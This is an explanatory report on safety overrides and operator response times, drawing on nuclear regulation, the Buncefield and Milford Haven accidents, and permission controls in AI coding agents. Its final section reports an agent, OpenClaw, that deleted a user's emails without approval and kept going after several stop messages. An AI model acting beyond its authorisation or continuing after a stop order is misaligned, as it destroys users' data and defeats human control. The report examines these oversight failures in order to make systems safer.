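Some automatic protections are designed to protect equipment rather than the reactor. A diesel generator may shut itself down when it overheats, which is sensible in normal operation but could leave a damaged reactor without power for its pumps. The NRC permits designers to block such a shutdown during an emergency if it is not essential. The system then only sounds an alarm, and operators must have enough time to respond. It is reasonable to risk destroying a generator to keep the core cool, and operators can decide when the risk is no longer worth taking.

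### What operators may do in Britain and Germany

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) goes further than the American completion rule. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, ONR expects designs to prevent operators from cancelling a correct safety action but let them add to it.

| State of the safety system | What the operator should be able to do in the first 30 minutes |
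|---|---|
| It has not started yet | Start it early, if this does not impair the overall protection |
| It is working, and a signal still calls for it | Neither stop it nor reduce it |
| It has failed or is not doing enough | Restore it, or make the plant safe in another way |

On 28 March 1979, the pressure kept falling after the emergency pumps started, so the low-pressure signal to run them would have stayed on. A plant built to meet the British expectation would have prevented the operators from throttling the flow while that signal lasted, and the core would probably have survived.

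The drawback, as with other hard protections, is that operators could not have intervened if a false signal had started the pumps. They would have had to watch the pumps fill a healthy system until water came out through the relief valves. Those valves can then stick open, creating the kind of leak that the pumps were supposed to make up for. Designers reduce the risk of a false start by having the system compare several sensors before it acts. The hard limit still seems the better choice for the first half hour, because uncovering the core is so much worse than overfilling the system.

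German rules were similar by the mid-1980s. *Reaktorschutzsystem und Überwachungseinrichtungen des Sicherheitssystems* (1985), from KTA, the country's nuclear standards committee, allows designers to let operators start, interrupt or reset a protective action by hand only in justified exceptions. The standard, which replaced a 1977 edition, also requires that the plant need no manual protective action to control an accident in the first 30 minutes.

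### The 30-minute rule

Several countries have this half-hour requirement, often called the 30-minute rule. Designers must show that the plant stays safe for 30 minutes if the operators do nothing. The rule allows operators to act sooner, but designers cannot count on them to do so.

ONR admits that the figure does not come from measurements of operators. It is a design principle, based on the view that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and many alarms are sounding. No study supported the four seconds that Boeing used for the 737 MAX either, but a mistake in the nuclear figure matters less. Boeing's assumption failed if pilots were slower than expected, while a plant that needs no operator action for half an hour is still safe if its operators need only ten minutes.

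Regulators start counting the time at different points. WENRA, the association of Western European nuclear regulators, counts from the event that begins the accident. ONR counts from the moment the control room receives an indication that the safety system is needed, so operators get the full half-hour even if detection is slow.

Suppose a fault occurs and the control room receives an alarm one minute later. A cautious analysis finds that the crew will understand the problem and be ready to act 12 minutes into the accident, but the designer still may not count on any action before minute 31. If the task takes 4 minutes, it ends at minute 35, so the design passes if the deadline is minute 50 and fails if it is minute 33. If the crew needed 40 minutes to be ready, the calculation would start from then instead.

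If somebody has to turn a valve elsewhere in the plant, the designer must add time for relaying the message, walking to the valve and turning it. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which ONR quotes, suggests 60 minutes for such actions. ONR also accepts shorter times for simple jobs. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls and only has to stop the crane.

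US practice has used timing tests more than one fixed period. ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set minimum response times that a designer had to allow before relying on a human action. If a proposed action failed the test, the designer had to automate it or change the system. The current version, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed in 2024), also covers how plants validate and track these times.

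The NRC considered imposing its own criteria for operator action. According to its *Item B-17*, the agency identified the issue in 1978, the year before the accident, because existing reactors needed operators to act in some emergencies. For a rough estimate in 1982, NRC staff assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail about once in 100 in the stressful early period of an emergency and once in 1,000 later.

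Automating more of the operators' tasks at 143 reactors would have cost about $72 million. The staff ranked the issue as medium priority, but warned that a detailed analysis could change the cost-benefit ratio by a factor of 10 to 100. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a General Electric paper from around 1991, reports that the NRC hoped to resolve the issue with a revised industry standard.

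In 2000, the NRC closed the issue without new requirements. It concluded that plants had dealt with the concern through better training, simulators, safety studies and symptom-based emergency procedures. Symptom-based procedures tell operators how to respond to what the plant is doing, such as water getting close to boiling, before they have worked out why. This reduces the delay caused by diagnosis, the slowest part of the response, whereas a fixed waiting period only allows time for it.

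### Time and reliability curves

The 30-minute rule assumes that operators can do nothing useful in the first 30 minutes and can act after that. Analysts who estimate the overall risk of an accident need a more gradual estimate of when operators can respond. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook of human reliability for the NRC, NUREG/CR-1278, gives a curve for the chance that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event correctly after a given time.

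| Time since a clear signal of the event | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed it | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 1 | – |
| 10 min | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| 20 min | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 30 min | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 60 min | 1 in 10,000 | 30 |
| About a day | 1 in 100,000 | 30 |

An uncertainty factor of 10 means the true value could plausibly be ten times higher or lower. Up to 30 minutes, the curve is very close to a lognormal distribution with a median of 4.6 minutes and a sigma of 0.61, almost the same spread as in the earlier invented example. Beyond 30 minutes, the handbook's estimates are more cautious than the lognormal, which at 60 minutes would give about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the table's value.

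To use the curve, an analyst starts with the time available and subtracts the time needed for everything except diagnosis. Suppose a crew must restore cooling within 28 minutes, the task takes 5 minutes and the pumps need 3 minutes to have an effect. That leaves 20 minutes for diagnosis, and the curve gives a 1% chance that the crew will not understand the problem in that time. If they also have a 1% chance of carrying out the task wrongly, the total chance of failure is about 2%. Ten more minutes would cut the chance of failing to diagnose the problem to 0.1%, but the total would only fall to 1.1%. At that point the designer would gain more by making the task easier.

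Swain and Guttmann based their curve largely on expert judgement because there were few measurements. Later experiments in US plant simulators supported its general shape, since crews' response times were roughly lognormal. The curve fits less well when the symptoms are confusing.

In an international study in a simulator at Halden, Norway, 14 crews of licensed operators had to identify and isolate a burst tube in a steam generator. One crew took longer than the 20 minutes allowed in the simple version. Seven took longer than the 25 minutes allowed in the harder version, in which a broken steam pipe obscured the symptoms and the usual radiation readings were missing.

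If everything except diagnosis took about ten minutes, the handbook's curve would predict a failure rate of 10% in the simple version and about 3% in the harder one. The crews' actual rates were 7% and 50%. Fourteen crews are too few for precise rates, but the gap in the harder version is too large to be due to chance. Handbook users can raise the estimate for unfamiliar events, but only if they foresee that an event will be confusing.

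Three Mile Island was another such case. The table gives a crew one chance in 10,000 of failing to diagnose an event within an hour, but the operators took more than two hours to diagnose theirs. The curve assumes a clear signal, which they never had. It is useful for comparing deadlines when the instruments can be trusted, but a low failure probability from it is poor evidence that people will recognize a false reading.

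### Digital control rooms and newer reactors

Computers now do much more in control rooms than they did in 1979. *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the NRC, describes automation that helps with starting the reactor, following procedures and finding the right display. One reason for automating is to save money, since staff account for over half of the cost of operating and maintaining a typical plant. Designers of small modular reactors hope to use smaller crews, which the NRC has identified as a potential safety issue.

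O'Hara and Higgins concentrate on adaptive automation, which takes on more or less of the work depending on conditions such as the operator's workload. In the experiments they reviewed, it generally improved performance and helped people understand what the automation was doing. It also helped them notice and recover from automation failures, which is the result most relevant to overrides. That result is also the least certain, because the research on it was limited and few of these systems were in use in real plants.

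Newer reactors change the operator's role more fundamentally by giving operators more time to act. Westinghouse designed the AP1000, which now runs in China and the United States, to cool itself by gravity and natural circulation for 72 hours after a design-basis accident, without operator action or outside power. In May 2025, the NRC approved a larger version of NuScale's small reactor, which the company designed to keep cooling indefinitely without operators or electricity.

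An extra 72 hours does nothing to prevent operators from doing harm by acting, as they did at Three Mile Island, even though under the timing formula it should make almost any override reliable. In a reactor that cools itself, the crew's main job after an accident is to check that the valves have moved and the water is flowing, and then to leave the system alone. They need an accurate indication of the valves' positions as much as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

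### Keeping an override for faults nobody foresaw

Operators can ruin a reactor by interfering, but O'Hara and Higgins give two reasons not to lock them out altogether. People have to deal with events that the designers did not anticipate, and they are the last defence when the automation itself fails. WENRA's rules likewise require that a protection system not prevent operators from taking correct actions in an accident.

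A person also ended the leak at Three Mile Island. The plant had no automatic function to recognise a stuck relief valve and close the backup valve behind it. A supervisor who arrived for the next shift suspected the leak and had the backup valve closed. It probably helped that the supervisor, unlike the operators already on duty, had not spent two hours believing that the system was too full.

The Fukushima Daiichi accident in 2011 is a stronger example. Unit 1 had a backup cooling system with a circuit that closed its valves if a pipe broke. The designers had made the circuit fail-safe, so when the tsunami flooded the plant's batteries and cut its power, it signalled the valves to close as if a pipe had broken. Closing them was the safe response to a broken pipe, but the plant had lost power and the reactor needed cooling. Operators tried to reopen two of the valves nearly three hours later,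 after some indicator lights came back, but by then the system could probably do little.

ONR's principle that operators should not be able to cancel a *correct* safety action is difficult to apply because a machine cannot determine whether its action is correct. The design therefore relies on whether the signal that triggers the action is still present. That test would have given the right result at Three Mile Island, but at Fukushima it would have kept the cooling valves shut.

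A reasonable compromise is to let operators start or strengthen a protection with one switch, but to make stopping one slower. Stopping it might require a key, a second person who has checked a different instrument, and a stated reason why the signal is false. At Three Mile Island, a few minutes' delay would have done no harm and might have led someone to ask why the pressure was falling. At Fukushima, the crew had hours to act and could still have overridden the circuit even with this rule, if they had known what it had done.

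## The Buncefield fuel depot: failed sensors and alarms that need an operator

On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overfilled at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. The tank's gauge had stuck two and a half hours before petrol began spilling over the top, and the control-room supervisors did nothing because no alarm sounded. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow automatically was not working either. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, probably because it was early on a Sunday and the industrial estate next door was quiet.

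### Control, alarm and automatic shutdown

Refineries, chemical plants and fuel depots usually have several layers of protection against the same danger. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade magazine, describes their order. The ordinary control system keeps the process within its normal range. If that system fails, the process reaches an alarm point, and an operator should step in. If the operator does not, the process reaches a trip point, where a safety system shuts it down.

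Suppose that petrol flows into a tank at 10 cubic metres a minute and the valve takes 5 minutes to close. The alarm sounds when the tank has room for 300 more cubic metres, and the trip acts when it has room for 100. The tank would overflow 30 minutes after the alarm, so the operator has 25 minutes to notice the alarm, understand it and start closing the valve. If nobody has acted after 20 minutes, the trip starts closing the valve, which is then shut 5 minutes before the tank would overflow.

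The layers help only if they can fail independently. If the alarm and the trip both used the gauge that the operator relies on to fill the tank, all three layers would fail if that gauge stuck.

### The night of the overflow

Most of the times below come from *Buncefield*, the COMAH Competent Authority's 2011 report on the underlying causes of the accident. The authority combines two regulators, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency.

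| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:50 on 10 December | A pipeline starts delivering petrol to Tank 912, which holds 6 million litres |
| 03:05 | The gauge sticks, and the level on the screen stops rising |
| By 05:37 | Petrol spills from vents in the tank's roof |
| Soon afterwards | Security cameras record white vapour spreading from around the tank |
| Shortly before the explosion | The flow rises from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge |
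| 06:01 | Someone presses the fire alarm button, and the vapour explodes almost immediately |

Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty filling controls* (2006) reported an earlier official estimate that the tank was full by 05:20. On either estimate, the supervisors had more than two hours, which was plenty of time to stop the pipeline even if doing so had taken half an hour. But they had no clear signal that anything was wrong.

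Once the tank overflowed, petrol escaped at a rate of at least 9,000 litres a minute, and the vapour cloud grew to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public saw the cloud and alerted the staff. Pressing the fire alarm button was a reasonable response, but it also started a pump for firefighting water, and a spark from that pump probably ignited the cloud.

### Three alarms that depended on one gauge

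Tank 912 had three high-level alarms in the control room, each set to a different fuel level. All three used the reading from the same gauge, which had stuck below the lowest alarm level, so none could sound.

The supervisors relied on these alarms to control routine filling. Each of the eight used them differently, and when storage space was short they sometimes let the fuel rise past the highest alarm level. The alarms had therefore become part of normal control instead of a backup to it, and a supervisor who was waiting for an alarm had no reason to worry if none sounded.

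The line on the level display had gone flat while the tank was filling, which was a sign that something was wrong. But the supervisors had one screen for all the tanks and could fully view only one tank at a time. That night, Tank 912's window was at or near the back of a stack, behind four others. The COMAH Competent Authority also found evidence that the supervisors were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank.

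Even a supervisor looking at the flat line might have misread it. Tanks often filled from a pipeline while lorries were drawing fuel from them, and if the two flows matched, the level would stay the same. To rule this out, a supervisor needed the pipeline's flow rate, which the control room did not have for this pipeline. Later versions of the gauge's software could sound an alarm when the level did not match the filling data, but the depot had not upgraded.

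The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. At other times they called the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never found the cause. The supervisors did not always log the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

A supervisor who spotted the problem would still have had trouble stopping the flow. The screen showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had connected it to the valves, and several supervisors did not know this. To stop this pipeline, they had to telephone another terminal or get someone to use an emergency control on the neighbouring site.

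### The switch and its missing padlock

The independent switch was meant to work without the gauge or the supervisors. A weight hung from it inside the tank. If the tank's floating lid rose far enough to lift the weight, the switch would sound an alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

An outside lever let technicians test the switch without filling the tank. Its three positions had very different effects:

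| Lever | Effect on Tank 912 |
|---|---|
| Raised | Simulates a high level, to test the alarm and shutdown |
| Horizontal | Normal operation |
| Lowered | Disables the switch |

The lowered position existed for other customers, who used the same switch to detect a low level and tested it by lowering the lever. It had no use on Tank 912. The lever needed a padlock to hold it horizontal, but the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made this clear. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in the lowered position after a test or drop into it.

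As a result, the switch was bypassed without anyone knowing. Regular testing normally protects against such hidden faults. If a switch fails at random, on average λ times a year, and technicians test it every τ years, the chance that it is not working when needed is about λτ/2. A switch that fails on average once in 50 years and is tested every year would be out of action about 1% of the time.

That formula assumes that the test leaves the switch working. If one test in ten leaves the lever down and nobody notices until the next test, the switch is out of action at least 10% of the time. Testing twice as often does not help, because each test brings the same risk. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal, which is better than a padlock that someone has to remember to put back.

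### What voting can do

Plants can install several sensors and combine their readings by voting, for example by acting when two out of three detect a danger. The voting rule affects both how often the system misses a danger and how often it shuts down when nothing is wrong, which is called a false trip.

As an invented example, suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a dangerously high level and a 1% chance of falsely reporting one during a delivery. Suppose too that the sensors fail independently and the depot takes 500 deliveries a year.

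| Rule for shutting down | Misses a real danger | False trip per delivery | False trips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only sensor reports danger | 1% | 1% | 5 |
| Either of two sensors reports it | 0.01% | 2% | 10 |
| Two out of three report it | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.15 |
| Both of two report it | 2% | 0.01% | 0.05 |

If either of two sensors can shut the process down, the system misses a danger only when both fail, so the chance is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If both must agree, one failure is enough to block the shutdown, and the chance is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. Two-out-of-three voting misses the danger when any two sensors fail or all three do:

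3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%

The same calculation with the roles reversed gives the rate of false trips. Acting on either of two sensors is the safest rule in theory, but ten needless shutdowns a year would tempt staff to bypass it. Two-out-of-three voting is popular because it is about 33 times better than a single sensor at avoiding both missed trips and false trips. It requires buying and maintaining two more sensors.

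### Faults that disable every sensor at once

These figures depend heavily on the sensors failing independently. They would change if there were also a 0.1% chance that one cause disabled all of them, such as a technician leaving every test lever in the wrong position.

| Rule | Misses with independent faults only | Misses with the common cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | 1% | 1.1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 0.11% |
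| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| Both of two | 2% | 2.1% |

The common cause barely raises the single sensor's miss rate, but it makes the either-of-two rule miss 11 times as many dangers and accounts for about nine in ten of that rule's misses. Adding sensors cannot solve this. With ten sensors, any one of which could trigger a shutdown, the system would still miss one danger in 1,000.

HSE's *Control systems*, a technical guide for hazardous sites, recommends duplicate sensors and voting to protect against random faults, and equipment of different types to protect against faults that identical units share. On Lufthansa 1829, two identical angle-of-attack vanes froze together, and the voting rejected the correct reading from the third.

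The gauge and the switch at Buncefield worked on different principles and failed for different technical reasons. But the same contractor maintained both, and the same poor fault records hid the condition of both. With the switch permanently disabled, preventing an overflow depended on the gauge and the supervisors alone, so the depot had less protection than its design suggested.

### Rules for bypassing a protection

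HSE expects plants to have procedures for authorising, securing, recording and reviewing each bypass, and for resetting the protection afterwards. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, goes further and allows a plant to keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis shows that other measures provide enough protection in the meantime.

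In the voting example, if technicians take one of the three sensors out of service and the system still requires two votes, both remaining sensors must work. The chance of missing a danger rises from 0.03% to 2%, nearly 70 times as high, even though the plant still has two good sensors. The system could instead act on a vote from either one, which would keep the protection strong but cause more false trips during the repair.

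Buncefield's staff had also tolerated faults they knew about. By early April 2004 they knew that Tank 912's previous high-level switch did not work, but they kept using the tank and did not get a new switch until 1 July. Another busy petrol tank was used without a working switch for at least nine months. A depot with a faulty switch could lower the tank's maximum filling level and have someone measure the tank by hand during each delivery, or stop using the tank.

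### When a plant may count an alarm as protection

Companies often want to include an alarm in their safety calculations, because it costs less than an automatic shutdown. After Buncefield, regulators, industry and trade unions agreed on conditions for this in HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). The protection has to include everything from the sensor to the valve, with the operator in between. It must also be independent of the failure that started the trouble, and the company must keep checking that it works. Tank 912's gauge alarms would have done badly:

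| Condition | Tank 912's gauge alarms |
|---|---|
| The alarm does not rely on the equipment whose failure caused the danger | They relied on the stuck gauge |
| The operator has a definite response to make | Each supervisor used the alarms differently |
| The operator can stop the process | The stop button did not work, so the supervisors had to telephone |
| There is enough time to finish | Doubtful, since supervisors sometimes filled past the highest alarm |
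| Regular checks show that the whole chain works | The gauge kept sticking, and nobody found out why |

Under IEC 61511, a company may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for an alarm that runs through the ordinary control system, even if the alarm is a good one. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, updated in 2020, applies the same limit to HSE inspections. If a company claims more than a tenfold reduction, the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together count as a safety system and have to meet much stricter requirements. The definition of a *Safety Related Alarm* from EEMUA, an association of engineering equipment users, also includes the operator's action in the calculation.

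The limit reflects how often people fail to respond correctly. HSE estimates that operators typically fail to respond correctly to one alarm in 10 in a well-designed system, and to one in 100 at best. To approach one in 100, a plant needs to take exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keep monitoring them.

The sensor and valve can also fail. Suppose the sensor fails 2% of the time, the operator 10% and the valve 3%. The chance that all three work is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.97, or 85.6%, so the alarm fails 14.4% of the time and reduces the risk only sevenfold. If the operator failed 1% of the time, the same equipment would reduce the risk 17-fold. According to HSE's fuel storage guidance, any system that includes an operator is unlikely to exceed the lowest of the standard's four safety levels, which covers reductions of 10 to 100 times.

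The one-in-ten figure is a planning assumption, and the Halden experiments with nuclear crews suggest that it suits only straightforward events. Claiming a tenfold reduction is therefore reasonable for an alarm with one obvious meaning and one response, but probably too optimistic for an alarm that an operator has to interpret.

### How long an operator needs

HSE divides an operator's response into detection, diagnosis and action, and advises companies to walk through the physical steps with the people who would carry them out. Someone may have to put on protective clothing, cross the site and find a valve they rarely use. The company should add time for uncertainty, hesitation and communication problems, which a rehearsal does not reproduce.

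API 2350, the US oil industry's standard for tank overfilling, sets default times for companies that have not calculated their own. Process Worldwide's *Reducing the risk of overfills* explains that these times cover detecting the level, raising the alarm and stopping the flow. They therefore correspond to response time plus system lag in the timing formula. Inspenet, an industry website, lists the times by tank category, from 0 (the most manual) to 3 (the most automated). The last two columns apply them to a tank of Buncefield's size filling at 900 cubic metres an hour.

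| Category | Default minimum time | Space to leave above the alarm | Share of a 6-million-litre tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 min | 900,000 litres | 15% |
| 1 | 45 min | 675,000 litres | 11% |
| 2 | 30 min | 450,000 litres | 7.5% |
| 3 | 15 min | 225,000 litres | 4% |

Each extra minute allowed for the operator to respond requires leaving another 15,000 litres of storage empty. Buncefield was handling four times as much fuel as in the late 1960s and was short of space, so its staff had a constant reason to fill the tanks higher. Unlike the nuclear 30-minute rule, API 2350 relies on the operator to finish responding within the time allowed.

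HSE also warns that operators may hesitate to shut down if they expect to be criticized for it. Staff at Buncefield understood that this pipeline had priority because the company could face a financial penalty for slowing or stopping it. That concern might have made them hesitate even if an alarm had sounded.

### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, the operators had far too many alarms. On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning disturbed the plant. A valve then stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid kept flowing into a vessel it could not leave. About five hours after the storm, a pipe in the overfilled system burst. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

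HSE's investigators found that the two operators on duty faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, one every 2.4 seconds. If an operator needs ten seconds to read an alarm and decide whether it matters, 275 alarms take one person 46 minutes, or two people 23 minutes if they split them evenly. The operators had hours to find the blocked vessel, but by the end the alarms were coming too fast for them to read the warnings about it.

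Adding an alarm can make a plant less safe, even if that alarm is sensible on its own. In an alarm flood, a single fault sets off dozens of alarms, and the one that points to the cause may look no different from the rest. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* therefore sets a test for every alarm, which must be useful to the operator, have a defined response, and leave enough time for that response. If the operator does not need to do anything, the plant can record the event without sounding an alarm.

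Software can also group related alarms or hide the less important ones during an upset. For instance, once a tank passes its highest alarm level, the operator no longer needs the alarm for the level below. HSE recommends such methods, but warns that plants need controls to bring hidden alarms back when they become relevant. A hidden alarm is effectively bypassed, and staff can forget it as easily as they can forget a lever or a closed valve.

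### Automatic shutdown after Buncefield

The British standards of 2009 made automatic shutdown the benchmark for petrol tanks with walls over 5 metres high that fill faster than 100 cubic metres an hour. The shutdown system should be physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. A company that wants to rely on an operator instead has to show that this reduces the risk to an equivalent level.

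The main technical objection to automatic shutoff is that closing a valve suddenly can send a damaging pressure surge back up the pipeline. The standards therefore allow the valve to close gradually, as long as the trip point is low enough to leave time for it. They also permit other measures where an automatic system would create a more serious danger elsewhere. For most tanks the case for automation is strong. Stopping a delivery by mistake is expensive and irritating, but a delivery, unlike a flight, can usually be interrupted safely.

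Automatic systems still need maintenance. *Failures of Overfill Prevention at Substantial Harm Oil Facilities* (2024), an alert from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes a near repeat of Buncefield at Bayamón, Puerto Rico, in October 2009. A petrol tank overflowed while a ship was unloading, and the explosion damaged hundreds of homes and businesses. The tank's automatic overfill protection was out of action and its mechanical gauge malfunctioned, just as both protections at Buncefield had failed four years earlier.

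The alert also cites a US Chemical Safety Board count of 18 tank overfills between 1972 and 2014, 11 of which led to a fire or explosion. The count shows that Buncefield was not a freak event, but it doesn't establish that most overfills ignite, because spills that do not ignite are less likely to be investigated.

The current edition of API 2350 requires staff to compare the planned level in a tank with the actual level at regular intervals during a delivery. They must also watch connected tanks that should not be receiving fuel, and keep control of the operation through shift changes. At Buncefield's flow of 550 cubic metres an hour, an hourly comparison would have revealed a shortfall of up to 550,000 litres by about 04:05, an hour and a half before the tank overflowed. But the supervisors needed the pipeline's flow rate to make that comparison, and nobody had given it to them.

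## AI software agents: permission settings and stopping a task midway

At Buncefield, the emergency stop button on the supervisors' screen did nothing because nobody had connected it to the valves. The owner of an AI agent had a similar problem in February 2026, when the agent began clearing out an email inbox. She sent several messages telling it to stop, but it continued until she reached the computer it was running on.

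An AI software agent combines an AI model, which chooses each step, with an ordinary program that carries out the step, for instance by running a command or editing a file. Because the program can check a step before carrying it out, agents commonly have permission settings that let some actions run automatically, require approval for others and block the rest.

### What two coding agents can do without asking

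Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both write and run software. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's permission modes. In Manual mode, the agent can read files without asking but needs approval for almost everything else. In "bypass" mode, nearly every action runs immediately, and Anthropic recommends this mode only on isolated machines. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, current versions normally start in auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews riskier actions in place of the user.

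In Codex, a sandbox limits what the agent's commands can reach, usually to the project's folder with no network access, and an approval policy determines when the agent has to ask for approval. The table compares auto mode with the standard Codex preset, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described it in May 2026.

| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with its "Auto" preset |
|---|---|---|
| Runs freely | Reading files, and editing them in the project folder | Reading files, and editing or running commands in the project folder |
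| Needs approval | Most other actions, from the classifier; anything on an "ask" list, from the user | Editing files elsewhere or using the network, from the user |
| Blocked | Anything on a "deny" list; by default also mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems and much else | Changing the project's version history from inside the sandbox |

Codex users can also send approval requests to an automatic reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company does this for its own staff. It also lets the agent reach expected websites, requires approval for unfamiliar ones and denies access to those on a blocked list.

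A deny rule in Claude Code applies in every mode, including bypass. The user can lift most of the classifier's blocks by giving permission in the chat, but the permission has to name whatever makes the action dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" does not allow the agent to overwrite a shared copy of the code, because the user has not named the branch (the line of work) that it would overwrite. This requirement makes it harder to permit something dangerous without thinking.

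### Who can change the settings

Users of Claude Code and Codex can change the permission mode during a session, and Claude Code has a keyboard shortcut for this. A company's administrator can choose the starting mode, but users can still switch. Codex goes back to the administrator's choice the next time it starts, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*.

Administrators can also set limits that users cannot override. In Claude Code they can turn auto mode off, and in Codex they can forbid running without a sandbox. Turning off auto mode now takes effect in Claude Code sessions that are already running, so an administrator can tighten supervision during a task.

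These checks can fail too. If Claude Code's classifier or Codex's automatic reviewer gives no usable answer, the action does not run. In June 2026, however, if Codex relied on OpenAI's system for distributing a company's rules over the internet, it ran without those rules when it had no valid stored copy and could not download them. A network fault could therefore remove a limit that the company thought was always enforced. Administrators could avoid this by also installing the rules on each machine.

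If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. That is sensible when someone is there to answer. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, so the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with the rest of the task.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Willison (2026) reproduces an account by Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, and describes her screenshot of a conversation with an agent called OpenClaw. Yue was running the agent on a Mac mini. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. These instructions had worked well on a small test inbox.

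The real inbox was much larger. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the program replaces earlier parts with a summary, which is called compaction. Yue wrote that her instruction was lost during compaction. The agent then began running commands to move old emails to the trash, and its notes included a plan to continue until it had cleared everything old.

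Yue could see the commands on her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked what the agent was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". None of these messages stopped it. She ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*.

Yue noticed the problem and reacted quickly. System lag caused most of the delay. At least two minutes passed between the first order to stop and when the agent stopped, plus however long it took her to reach the computer.

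The harm also built up gradually, whereas the formula assumes a single deadline. If the agent started at 6:00 and trashed emails at a steady rate, a stop command that worked at 6:01 would have saved about two thirds of the emails it had trashed by 6:03. Stop commands are much less useful against a single quick, destructive command, which may finish before anyone has read it.

PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* quotes a reply on X claiming that the single word "stop" would have aborted the task. If so, Yue's longer messages failed because the program treated them as ordinary conversation. A frightened person cannot be expected to remember the exact wording, so an emergency stop should be a button, or at least work with any message that clearly means stop.

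The number of emails is uncertain. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, puts it at hundreds. Yue does not say in her posts whether she recovered them. She could probably have restored most of them, because the commands moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

Yue called the episode a rookie mistake, but the way she had to give the instruction was also weak. She had asked the model to wait for her approval, and nothing enforced that request once the model no longer had it. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, instructions in a prompt influence what the model tries to do, while the program enforces the permission rules. Claude Code's classifier does treat "don't push" in the chat as a reason to block, but Anthropic warns that compaction can also remove that message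 and recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee. An agent that only has to suggest deletions could also do its job with read-only access to the inbox.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. For Claude Code, it measured the length of each turn, which starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

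People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action is approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also be giving the agent harder tasks, and Claude Code's default at the time pushed new users towards approving each step.

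The interruption rate also does not show whether people step in soon enough. Many interruptions have nothing to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can mean that the agent is making fewer mistakes or that people are missing more of them.

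Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because another AI model classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Claude Code also paused to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. These pauses don't require the user to react quickly, but they happen only if the model detects its own uncertainty, and in Yue's case nothing prompted the agent to ask.

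### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people get so many requests that they stop reading them closely. Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence that users had stopped reading closely, because most requests are probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, but people often reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

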